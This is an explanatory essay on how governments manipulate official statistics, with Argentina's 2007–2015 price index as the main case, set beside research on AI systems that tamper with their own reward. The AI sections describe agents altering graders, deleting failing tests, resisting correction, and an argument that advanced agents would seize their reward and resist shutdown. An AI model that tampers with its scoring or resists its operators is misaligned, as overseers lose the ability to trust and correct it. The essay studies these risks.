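# How Governments and AI Systems Tamper With the Measurement of Their Own Performance

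## Who measures a government, and what counts as tampering

Official statistics are the figures that governments publish on their countries' prices, output, jobs, population and public finances. Voters use them to judge a government, lenders use them to set its interest rates, and international bodies use them to check whether it has kept an agreement. The government being judged usually funds the office that produces the figures and supplies much of the raw data, and some governments have used that position to change the figures. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. They train and test AI systems by scoring the systems' work, and some systems have altered the program that does the scoring.

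### How a statistical office makes a figure

A consumer price index tracks the prices that households pay, and newspapers call its yearly rate of change inflation. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the index by calculating each month how the cost of an imaginary basket of household purchases has changed. Its statisticians cannot price every product on sale, so they choose items to represent the rest. The 2026 basket holds 760 items, and the additions include houmous and dashboard cameras (ONS, 2026). Collectors gather prices in shops and online, and since the February 2026 index, supermarkets' till records have covered about half of the grocery market.

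Each group of items then gets a weight equal to its share of household spending. Housing and household services have a weight of 31.4 percent, and food and soft drinks 8.7 percent. The headline figure is approximately the sum of each group's price change multiplied by its weight. ONS (2026) put that figure at 3.1 percent for the year to July 2026, using the version of the index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. Housing and household services rose 4.1 percent, contributing about 1.3 percentage points (0.314 × 4.1), while food rose 1.3 percent, contributing about 0.1. Because housing rose faster than food, anyone who could shift weight from housing to food would lower measured inflation without altering any price.

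The arithmetic is simple, but statisticians have to decide much of what goes into it. Choosing the items, ONS says, "remains a matter of judgement". Statisticians also have to decide whether a household consumes a car when the dealer delivers it, when the buyer pays for it or over the years of driving it, and ONS acknowledges that there is "no simple answer". Discounts require similar decisions. In early 1996 electricity companies in England and Wales took about £50 off every household's bill. The statisticians treated the money as extra household income, so the index did not fall. When the end of a levy on fossil fuels later cut bills again, they counted the cut as a lower price. Their reasons both times came from international accounting guidelines and from precedent. A government anxious about inflation would have preferred to count both cuts as lower prices.

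### Principal, measured party and measurer

Any measurement of performance involves three parties. The principal wants the measurement and acts on it, the measured party is the one being assessed, and the measurer produces the number. When inflation is measured, voters and creditors are the principals, the government is the measured party, and the statistical office is the measurer. When a company trains an AI system, the company is the principal, the system is the measured party, and the measurer is a grader, meaning the program, model or person that scores the system's work.

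Unlike a pupil sitting a public examination, a government employs its own examiner. Prewitt (2010), in *What Is Political Interference in Federal Statistics?*, begins from the fact that politicians fund and supervise the statistical agencies of the United States. The political scientists Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, point out that only the state holds the data needed to produce the figures. The balance of payments, a country's record of its economic transactions with the rest of the world, draws on data from customs, ports, tax offices, bank regulators and the central bank, among others. Pressure on any of them can alter the data before the statistical office receives them.

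Principals outside the government often have little to check the figures against. While Jordan was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the late 1990s, its authorities reported growth of about 5 percent a year. Revised data in 1998 showed growth of about 1 percent. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* includes the episode in a short list of cases from around the world.

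### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

By the 1970s, social scientists had noticed that measurements tend to become less reliable once decisions depend on them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, saw this in monetary policy. Central banks had begun to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, and each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

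Goodhart later called this a throwaway line that rested on limited observation (*Goodhart's law*, 2018). Most people now know it in the wording of Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name more broadly still, for any case in which people push a metric so far that further pushing is useless or harmful. Goodhart's 2018 account adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back from intervening when they notice someone manipulating the outcome.

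Goodhart's law can hold without dishonesty, since a relationship can collapse because people adjust to a new policy. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, was writing about corruption in the ordinary sense. His law, from the mid-1970s, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

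Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he offered one useful comparison from Chicago. Officials there took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few when taking the census, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. If he was correct, a statistic's clean record is little evidence that it will stay reliable once much more depends on it.

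### Gaming, tampering and capture

Campbell's examples mix two kinds of behaviour that call for different remedies. One is gaming, which means raising a score in ways the principal did not want while leaving the measuring process alone. For example, staff at one employment office held quick and ineffective interviews when they were rated by the number of cases they handled. The count of cases was accurate, but it was a poor guide to whether people found suitable work.

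Tampering means changing the measuring process or its output so that the score rises without better performance. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers left some complaints out of the records, or held them back until they had solved the crime. The rate went up, and nobody outside the police had a separate list of complaints to check the records against.

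Capture is lasting control over the body that does the measuring, through its staff, pay, rules, data or right to publish. Argentina's government gained this control in January 2007, when it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index with a loyalist. A better-designed target can reduce gaming but not the falsification of records. Correcting one false figure achieves little if a captured office will produce the next.

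### Four ways to move an official figure

How a government tampers with statistics depends largely on what kind of statistical office it faces. Aragão and Linsi use documents and interviews on Argentina, Brazil and Greece to distinguish four methods, ranging from the bluntest to the most discreet.

In outright manipulation, the government makes statisticians publish a figure that no accepted method could produce, even though they know roughly what the right figure is. In the 1970s, the leader of the Central African Republic reportedly had about a million people added to a census that had counted about two million. Manipulation like this requires a very strong executive and a statistical office with almost no independence. It also risks a scandal, because several people know the true result.

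Officials can choose a convenient guess when their country's statistical office lacks the staff or surveys to find the true figure. Morten Jerven, an economic historian who visited statistical offices in West Africa, found governments without even a reliable population count or estimate of national income. A minister there can press a statistician to raise a guess without having to suppress a true figure, and the statistician may not feel that he is lying.

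When a statistical office is competent but open to pressure, a government can exploit the choice of method. International manuals often allow several ways of calculating the same thing, and politicians press for the one that gives the most favorable result. The published figure then meets international standards, but Aragão and Linsi still call it manipulation if the statisticians would have published a different one without that pressure.

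The remaining method, indirect management of the inputs, works even against a capable and independent office. The government doesn't need the statisticians' consent, because it rearranges its own affairs so that a correct calculation gives a more flattering result. Shortly before the euro began, France took over the pension obligations of the telephone company France Télécom in return for a single payment of 37.5 billion francs. The payment counted as revenue immediately, while the pensions would fall due over many later years. This helped bring the French deficit just under 3 percent of GDP, the limit for joining the currency. By the definitions above, this was gaming because nobody altered the calculation, whereas the other three methods are tampering.

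These categories leave out suppression. In 2005 political supervisors at the US Justice Department told the head of its statistics bureau to cut references to harsher police treatment of black and Hispanic drivers from a news release about a study. He refused. According to press reports, the department put the study online without any announcement and moved him to a lesser post. The categories also leave out control over the rules themselves, which *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* ranks as the most sophisticated form of manipulation. The European Union's definition of government debt excludes unpaid bills to suppliers. Statisticians wanted to change this in 2013, but the member states' treasuries refused. Belgium's unpaid bills were between 1 and 1.5 billion euros before 2006 and have exceeded 5 billion since 2014.

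Aragão and Linsi found that outright manipulation was rare in their three cases, a last resort after quieter methods had failed. They chose governments that had been caught, so their study cannot show how common any of the methods is. But outright manipulation is presumably the easiest method to catch, which makes its rarity in this sample more significant. All three countries were also democracies to some degree, and a dictator may have less need for the quieter methods. The statistical studies that Aragão and Linsi review find the strongest signs of manipulation when governments face externally imposed targets, upcoming elections or financial trouble.

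### Where judgment ends and interference begins

All this assumes that we can tell which figures have been manipulated. Aragão and Linsi take their test from Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau. He defines political interference as seeking an advantage for a party or region by "shaping the production of a statistical product" in a way that a nonpartisan statistical agency has judged to be wrong.

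In testimony to Congress, Prewitt (2020) divided the life of a statistic into three stages. Politicians decide what a census is for, professionals produce it, and politicians decide how to use the results. He defines interference as meddling in the production stage, for instance by overruling the agency's best judgment on how to measure something, denying it up-to-date methods, or insisting on approving a major product before release. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce ordered a citizenship question added to the census against the advice of the Census Bureau, which expected the question to cut cooperation by about six percent. Prewitt treats that order as interference. In 2020 the president announced that he would leave undocumented residents out of the count that allots seats in Congress. Prewitt thought this harmful to public trust, but it fell outside his definition because it concerned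 the use of the numbers.

Nobody needs to know the true value to apply this test, which is useful because Aragão and Linsi argue that many indicators don't have one. International manuals allow different methods because countries differ in their economies and in the data they have. Two researchers calculated what foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies were worth, using only methods that the IMF's manual accepts, and got answers from 22 to 156 percent of Danish GDP. Aragão and Linsi concede that the example may be extreme. But if an honest office could have published either number, the number alone can't show whether the office tampered with it. The evidence has to come from who chose the method and whether they had already seen the result.

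*The manipulation of official statistics as corruption* rejects uncertainty about a statistic's right value as a reason to use milder terms for manipulation. It argues that bending official figures for political ends is corruption, whether or not any law forbids it, and that milder terms help to preserve the status quo. The two positions are closer than they sound, since someone can doubt what the right value of Danish investment is and still recognise that a census is false when a million people were added to it by order.

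Prewitt's test has its own weakness, because it relies on outsiders being able to see the government overrule a nonpartisan agency. Once the government captures the agency, there may be no disagreement to observe. Outsiders then need some other protection or source of information.

Governments, lenders and AI developers have tried five main safeguards against tampering. An independence law gives the statistical office, rather than ministers, control over its methods, releases and staff. In an external audit, a body that the measured party does not control checks the figures. An outside measure estimates the same thing from data that the measured party does not produce, such as satellite images or online prices. An automatic instrument records and transmits readings without passing them through anyone who answers to the measured party. Penalties punish those caught tampering with fines, dismissal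 or the loss of a loan.

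## Theory: when it pays to change the measurement

Whether a safeguard is strong enough depends on what the measured party gains from a higher score and what it risks by faking one. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the 1980s, usually with a principal who pays an agent (their word for the measured party) according to a measurement of the agent's work. AI researchers have since modelled programs with access to the mechanism that scores them.

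### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an American dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected the bonus to make teachers drill the narrow skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

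In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The two compete for the teacher's time. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is then:

bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + R)

Here B₁ is what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more effort on thinking skills. The displacement rate, d, is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. R is a risk term that grows with the test's error and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay, because the school has to compensate a teacher whose income depends partly on luck.

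Suppose B₁ is 10 and d is one half. If B₂ is 8, the top of the fraction is 6, so some bonus is worthwhile. If B₂ is 20, the top is zero, and the school should pay no bonus even if the test is perfectly accurate. If B₂ is above 20, the formula gives a negative bonus, meaning extra pay for lower scores. A teacher could earn that by lowering the scores on purpose, so the school does best to pay no bonus.

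Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't write courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, that the builder can switch attention freely between care and speed, and that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Under these assumptions, a builder offered any bonus for speed will attend only to speed, and the homeowner will get nothing of value. Without a bonus, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This would explain why renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, though Holmstrom and Milgrom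 acknowledge another possible reason, which is that customers often change the design halfway through and this would void a deadline clause.

So far this is all gaming, since the test and the completion date remain accurate. Tampering comes up mostly in the footnotes. One is about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Another is about an agent who can manipulate the performance measure. Manipulation wastes resources, so the principal should set the bonus where this waste balances the extra work the bonus induces. With suitable costs, the best bonus is the same as for a noisy measure that can't be manipulated.

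The practical advice is to attach smaller rewards and penalties to a measure that someone can corrupt. An employer can do that by paying a fixed salary. But voters can't agree to stop caring about inflation, and a lender has to judge a borrower by something. Treaties can increase the incentive to tamper by attaching a large reward to a threshold, as happened with the deficit limit for joining the euro.

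### Falsification and collusion

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, model two parties who share an uncertain income, which one of them can make look different from what it is, at a cost. They look for the best contract that leaves this party no reason to lie. For a wide range of costs, that contract sets the same payment for all incomes below a certain level. Above that level, the payment rises with reported income, but by less than a dollar for each dollar.

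If the payment rises too steeply with reported income, hiding income becomes profitable. For example, if hiding a dollar costs 30 cents and the contract takes 50 cents of every extra dollar reported, hiding a dollar saves 20 cents. If the contract takes only 25 cents, hiding a dollar loses 5 cents. So the less it costs to hide income, the less the payment can depend on reported income.

A flatter contract also shares risk less well, so preventing every lie can do more harm than good. Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract may allow some falsification, though not at the highest incomes. By this reasoning, a few falsified figures don't prove that the principal chose the wrong contract.

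Lacker and Weinberg treat the difficulty of lying as fixed, but a government can make lying easier by winning over the people who would expose it. The economist Jean Tirole studied this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The principal sees the worker's output but can't tell whether it came from hard work or favourable conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions, and can hide it but not forge it. When conditions are favourable, the worker wants the supervisor to hide the proof, because the worker can then produce an ordinary result with little effort and be paid as if it had taken hard work.

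The supervisor will take a bribe to stay silent unless the principal pays enough for the proof. If exposure would cost the worker 100, a reward of 60 for reporting is too small, because the worker can offer the supervisor 80 and both will be better off. The principal has to raise the reward to 100 or reduce what the worker stands to lose. Proof of difficult conditions will be revealed anyway, because it helps the worker and the supervisor gains nothing by hiding it.

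In a statistical office, the bribe may be a promotion, a larger budget or the chance to keep one's job. Statisticians don't normally earn a bonus for publishing a figure that embarrasses the minister, so a minister who controls their careers has no competing reward to beat. The office's cooperation is also more valuable than that of Tirole's supervisor, because the office can invent evidence as well as withhold it, while the supervisor can only withhold it.

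### What capture is worth

An invented example can quantify the value of a cooperative measurer. A measured party gains b for every point on its reported score and can add t false points. Each false point has a probability p of being exposed, which brings a penalty F, so the expected penalty is pF per point. Adding the points also takes kt²/2 in effort. Each further point takes more effort than the last because a bigger lie needs more forged records and more people to keep quiet.

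The expected gain is (b − pF)t − kt²/2. It rises with each false point until the cost of the next one, kt, equals its net value, b − pF. As long as b is greater than pF, the gain is therefore largest at (b − pF)/k false points, where it equals (b − pF)²/(2k).

Let b be 10, F 50, p 0.1 and k 1. The expected penalty is 5 per point, so the measured party adds 5 false points and gains 12.5. Now suppose it captures the measurer, for instance by putting a loyalist in charge of the office. Fewer people inside will expose the figures, so p falls to 0.02, and the staff help to produce them, so k falls to 0.5. The measured party now adds 18 points and gains 81, so capture is worth 68.5 to it.

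A principal might respond by checking the figures more often. Raising p to 0.2 makes the expected penalty equal to the gain, and ordinary tampering stops. But if those checks run through the measurer, capture still cuts p to 0.02 and yields 81. Because ordinary tampering now yields nothing, capture's advantage over it rises from 68.5 to 81, so the additional checks increase the incentive to capture the measurer.

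| Situation | p | k | False points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Better checks | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Captured measurer | 0.02 | 0.5 | 18 | 81 |
| Captured measurer, with a check beyond its reach | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the stake and the penalty held fixed, only a strong check that capture cannot reach removes the incentive. If the outside check leaves p at 0.1 after capture, the measured party still gains 25 from a captured office. Doubling the penalty F to 100 ends ordinary tampering, but a captured office still yields 64, and F would have to reach 500 to deter tampering there. Lowering the stake b, as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise, does more. Halving it to 5 also ends ordinary tampering and cuts the gain from a captured office to 16.

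The example leaves out what the government loses by capturing the office. An independence law that makes it hard to dismiss the head of the office deters capture if the government would lose more by breaking or evading the law than it would gain from capture. That loss may have to be large, because the government has to take over the office only once and benefits from every release afterwards. Over ten releases, a gain of 81 each time adds up to 810.

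### Programs that can reach their own reward

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when such a program has an incentive to alter the process that produces the reward. They distinguish the observed reward, which the program receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the scoring matched the designer's wishes. They call tampering an instrumental goal, meaning a way to obtain reward, if the program can change the scoring process and the change raises its observed reward. Their definitions, like those used here for governments, exclude gaming.

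Their running example is a small grid on which a program pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so each diamond should earn +1 and each rock −1. Two squares on the grid hold these values, and the program flips a value's sign by stepping on its square. Stepping on a third square, which represents the user, sets both values to what the designer intended. The values start out reversed, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. A program that maximizes observed reward will set both values to +1 and then deliver both rocks and diamonds.

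To find incentives to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the program's actions through the scoring rule to its reward, the program cannot gain by changing the rule. If there is such a chain, the program might gain, but the diagram alone isn't enough to tell whether it would.

One remedy is to have the program score each plan by the rule in force when it makes the plan. Rewriting the rule then gains the program nothing, because the current rule gives no credit for points that a future rule would award. In the worked example, this sets b to zero for false points. Unlike employers and voters, the designer of a program can, at least in principle, choose the motives of the party being measured.

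A program built this way may still resist correction. If it plans with the expectation that a new rule would change its later actions, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose a program that plans as though its present rule will govern all its later actions, even though this is false. Such a program gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it passes the user's square, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

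Another remedy treats the intended rule as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The program then consults the user as soon as it can, because it benefits from learning what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues mention that such a program might even forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to specify correctly how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes. If the designer gets this wrong, the program may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

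These remedies protect the scoring rule but not the information that goes into it. In another version of the grid, the program sees only four nearby squares through a camera and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The rule still works but counts diamonds that don't exist, much as a statistical office would if someone altered the customs records before it received them. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the program's internal estimate of where the diamonds are instead of the raw picture. A program that has taped a picture to its lens can still keep track of the real diamonds, so the trick doesn't raise its score. This works only if the scoring rule can interpret those internal estimates correctly, which is difficult when the program is a large neural network.

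The guarantees also depend on assumptions that can fail. For example, the scoring rule must affect the world only through the program's actions. If others can read the rule, a program might gain by changing the rule to convince them that it will cooperate. A badly chosen rule remains open to gaming under any of these designs. Everitt and colleagues turned to incentives because they doubted that isolation or encryption would protect the reward process indefinitely from more capable programs. If they are right, the solution to the worked example, a check that the program cannot reach, may not exist for a sufficiently capable AI system.

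### How far an advanced agent would go

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning would take control of its own reward and defend that control against people. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the reasoning with a thought experiment about a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward.

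From what the agent has observed, the reward could equal either the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. The agent can find out which by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent's best plan from then on is to control what the camera films.

This argument rests on several assumptions that Cohen lists. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of a test, and it must lose little by running the test. It must also not begin with a strong bias towards the explanation that involves the box. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail this last condition, because "winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates the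 game, so the program would never test the more complicated theory. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its ordinary work is not protected by this bias.

One interviewer suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer theory, in which the reward is the number in the image unless someone presses the button that cancels it. That theory fits the new data just as well. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether adding enough complications of this kind could make the camera explanation too unwieldy for the agent to consider.

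Tampering leads to catastrophe only under two more assumptions, that some way of gaining lasting control exists and that the agent would prevail over the people trying to stop it. Operators would notice modest tampering and switch the agent off, so the agent would also have to prevent them from doing so. It would then have reason to guard against rarer threats, even a comet, because any action that cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million would be worth taking. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a contest for energy that leaves people without enough to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

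The measured party in the worked example stops at 18 false points even after capture, because each further point takes more effort. Cohen's agent has no such stopping point, since it faces no penalty for effort unless a designer builds one in, and Cohen thinks it is unclear how to do that. The most extreme part of the conclusion therefore depends on an agent that maximizes without limit over a very long future. To avoid it, Cohen suggests, among other options, agents that look only a short way ahead and agents that avoid risk. Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning, but expects normal progress to produce agents that satisfy it without any special effort.

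### Planned and reinforced tampering

Everitt and Cohen analyze agents that maximize reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that training normally produces such agents. On this view, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, making the computations that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish, grasp it and drop it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but nothing in its training has favoured pursuing the button. Pressing the button would also train the robot to pursue buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, which is a poor plan by the standards it has acquired.

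Turner argues that selecting programs for high reward need not produce programs that seek reward, just as evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it as a goal. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours programs that head for red objects as much as programs that seek reward.

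Turner's argument has limits, and Turner acknowledges several of them. It addresses algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without planning from an explicit model of the world, so it applies less to the planning agents in Cohen's argument. Turner had not yet worked out how the argument changes for a language model already trained on a large body of text. Turner also concedes that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen computations about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. Cohen similarly argues that an agent facing one unfamiliar task after another has to work out what earns reward in each. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, and much of it is about what varied training does to a capable system. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, a case Turner left open.

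The dispute distinguishes two ways an AI system might come to tamper. In planned tampering, the system predicts that changing the grader will raise its score and changes it for that reason. In reinforced tampering, the system happened to alter the measurement during training, received a high reward, and so became more likely to do it again. A coding program might delete a failing test because it has worked out how the grader counts failures, or because deletions preceded high scores in training, without predicting anything about its score.

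The two programs leave the same evidence, but they should behave differently when conditions change. A planner can tamper at the first opportunity, by a method it has never used, and it should stop when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. All the economic models above describe planners. A reinforced habit can appear only where training has rewarded something similar, and it may continue after it stops earning reward. If a tester credibly told both programs that deleting tests no longer affects the score, the planner should stop deleting them, but the program acting from habit may continue. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" can include both kinds of program, because it covers any agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task, whether or not the agent represents reward internally.

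Developers can prevent reinforced tampering by controlling what happens in training. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of reach while a program might still press it by accident, and developers can also withhold reward from any attempt in which they find tampering. A clean training record offers less assurance about a planner, which may have lacked an opportunity to tamper or expected to be caught. Developers therefore have to change what a planner would gain by tampering.

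Training can also turn a habit into the deliberate pursuit of a high score. If a program happens to compute that an act will score well, and it does, training strengthens that computation along with the act. Turner describes this as one route to an agent that cares about reward for its own sake. Penalties carry a related risk when graders catch only some of the tampering, because training then favours the tampering they miss.

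## The Argentine price index, 2006 to 2015

For most of 2006, Argentina's government tried to lower the official inflation rate without replacing the people who calculated it. In early 2007 it replaced them, and official inflation soon fell far below independent estimates. Former staff, prosecutors and economists documented the episode in enough detail to show how well each safeguard worked against a determined government.

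### An election and an indexed debt

The National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) produced a consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires, which served as the national headline figure. Voters had begun to worry about inflation, and President Néstor Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, would be running to succeed him in the 2007 election. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index department, thinks the election was the main motive for what followed.

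Part of the government's debt also depended on the index. After defaulting in 2001, the government had offered its creditors peso bonds that rose in value with measured inflation. By 2007, according to Aragão and Linsi, 39 percent of the public debt was linked to the index. Bevacqua says one official told her that the aim was to short-change foreign bondholders.

Suppose the government owes 100 pesos on an indexed bond and prices rise 25 percent in a year. An accurate index raises the debt to 125 pesos, which buys what 100 pesos bought a year earlier. If the index shows only 10 percent, the debt rises to 110 pesos and the bond loses 12 percent of its real value. After four such years, it would have lost 40 percent.

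### The list of shops

In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade and a close ally of the president, asked to meet INDEC's technicians, saying he wanted to understand how they measured inflation. At the meeting he pressed Bevacqua's team for the exact products in the index and the addresses of the shops where INDEC collected prices. Aragão and Linsi, who interviewed Bevacqua and used prosecutors' files from 2007, presume that Moreno meant to pressure those shopkeepers to adjust their prices. The statisticians would then have correctly calculated a low figure from those shops' prices, even if prices were still rising everywhere else.

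The technicians refused, since Argentine law let them keep such details secret. Over the following months, Moreno had his own staff monitor the production of the index. He questioned individual prices, called the method "unpatriotic" and proposed changes to it. Bevacqua remembers the requests and threats becoming daily. INDEC's staff still refused to cooperate.

The office's routines also protected the index, because staff had to cross-check every entry on a secure computer system and outsiders could see enough of the process to notice interference. Altering a few prices would have achieved little, because the index combines so many of them. The price of an item with a weight of 0.5 percent must fall by 20 percent to lower the total by 0.1 percentage points. Anyone aiming for a particular headline figure would have had to change many prices and involve many people.

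### A new director and new data

In January 2007, unexpected changes in the prices of lettuce and prepaid mobile phone cards raised a question about how INDEC should treat them. The government took the opportunity to force Bevacqua out and install Beatriz Paglieri, a loyalist. Aragão and Linsi date the change to the end of January, while Michael Soltys dates it to 7 February in his Buenos Aires Times column *Lies, damned lies and statistics* (2026).

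The secrecy rules and cross-checks had held Moreno off for about eight months, but they all depended on INDEC's own staff, so replacing staff disabled them all at once. This sequence fits the worked example in the previous section, in which better internal checks make capture more valuable. Moreno tried the less conspicuous methods before the takeover, but a single case can't prove that the checks provoked it.

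Paglieri's team began with changes that might have passed for ordinary choices of method. It switched the index to a type of health insurance whose price had varied less. It replaced its hotel survey with figures from the government-controlled Tourism Secretariat. It left out some foods when their prices moved "abnormally". These changes lowered measured inflation, but not by enough.

The office then began to exclude every price that had risen by more than 15 percent. It filled most of the gaps with prices that the trade secretary had agreed with associations of producers and distributors. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted items rise by 10 percent and one rises by 40 percent, the correct average is 13 percent. If the office replaces the 40 percent rise with an agreed rise of 5 percent, it publishes 9.5 percent. The rule excludes more prices when inflation is higher, because more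 of them cross the threshold.

The agreed prices also let the government supply its own data, because the index could record an official price whether or not any shop was charging it. Moreno had earlier sought the list of shops so that he could influence what they charged, but he had failed to get it.

According to *Political power and the Argentine statistical system* (2017), the government transferred or dismissed many technicians, and the distortions spread beyond prices to GDP, employment, foreign trade and almost every other series. Some of these distortions followed from the price index, because statisticians need prices to calculate real output and set the poverty line. INDEC eventually stopped calculating poverty. The Wilson Center's *Lies, damn lies* reports that President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner claimed at a United Nations meeting in Rome in 2015 that Argentina had less poverty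 than Germany. Her claim relied on an official rate of 4.7 percent for 2013, when private analysts thought as many as one in three Argentines could be poor.

### How outsiders could tell

Provincial agencies outside the national government's control produced separate price indices for Rosario and Santa Fe. Aragão and Linsi found that the Buenos Aires index tracked both closely until 2007 and then diverged from them systematically. By February 2011, official inflation was 10 percent a year and most outside estimates were between 20 and 30 percent, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*, a magazine report from that spring.

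Prices can rise at different rates in different cities, so a gap alone would not prove tampering. The best test came from an inquiry that President Fernández de Kirchner commissioned in July 2009, in which five public universities examined INDEC. They finished a year later, then waited more than three months for the economy minister to accept their report. The government had still not published it in the spring of 2011, when INDEC's head told a radio station that she had not read it. Four of the universities did not publish their findings because they depended on state money and feared retaliation. The University of Buenos Aires, which had more autonomy, published its findings online.

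Its economists compared the national index with those of Córdoba, Santa Fe and San Luis provinces. They measured the fit with R², a statistic that equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. R² was 0.67 up to late 2006 and 0.35 from December 2006 to February 2010. If differences in method or local prices had caused the weaker fit, it should have appeared before 2007 as well.

The economists also found a contradiction in INDEC's figures. Between March 2007 and April 2010, its wage index rose 80 percent and its price index rose 28 percent. If both were right, the average wage bought about 41 percent more after three years, which the economists found hard to explain without a large rise in productivity. A captured office that falsifies one series has to adjust all the related ones to avoid contradictions like this.

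### Fines for rival figures

In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen economic consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain how they estimated inflation or face fines. The letters invoked a consumer law against misleading advertising. INDEC, by then under political control, reviewed the replies even though the consultancies' estimates competed with its own. The government fined one consultancy's director about 500,000 pesos, and Bevacqua, who had started her own price index, received a similar fine. Soltys' column also describes legal persecution of INDEC staff and of economists who published alternative figures, including Marco Lavagna, who later ran INDEC.

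In March 2011 one firm responded to the pressure by announcing that it would stop publishing inflation figures, citing "unjust persecution". The chief economist of FIEL, another firm, expected most firms to eventually decide that an index wasn't worth the fines. GlobalCapital found that none of the targeted firms intended to pay for the time being, and it doubted that the government had a legal basis for the penalties.

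But the government could not stop people who needed to know the inflation rate from looking beyond the official figures. Argentina's main labour confederation, a government ally, checked supermarket prices itself, and its unions were winning annual raises of 20 to 30 percent. The education ministry gave teachers 30 percent when official inflation was 10 percent. Bevacqua said that even the labour ministry used her figures. A pollster who worked for the government told the magazine that he paid no attention to INDEC's figures.

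### What the government saved and lost

Miguel Kiguel, an economist and former finance secretary, estimated by 2011 that the false index had cut Argentina's debt by $22 billion and its interest payments by $800 million. The government took advantage of this. By the end of 2013, when Moreno left office, it had repaid a large share of the indexed debt on favourable terms, according to Aragão and Linsi.

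The savings came partly from foreigners but increasingly from Argentines, whose state pension system held most of the public debt by 2011. The official inflation figure lost most of its political value once people stopped believing it. An official rate of 10 percent cannot restrain wage claims if unions negotiate from their own surveys. Businesses and households turned to other measures, including one built from online prices, and INDEC's accurate statistics lost credibility along with its false ones. Aragão and Linsi judged in 2020 that INDEC had still not fully recovered.

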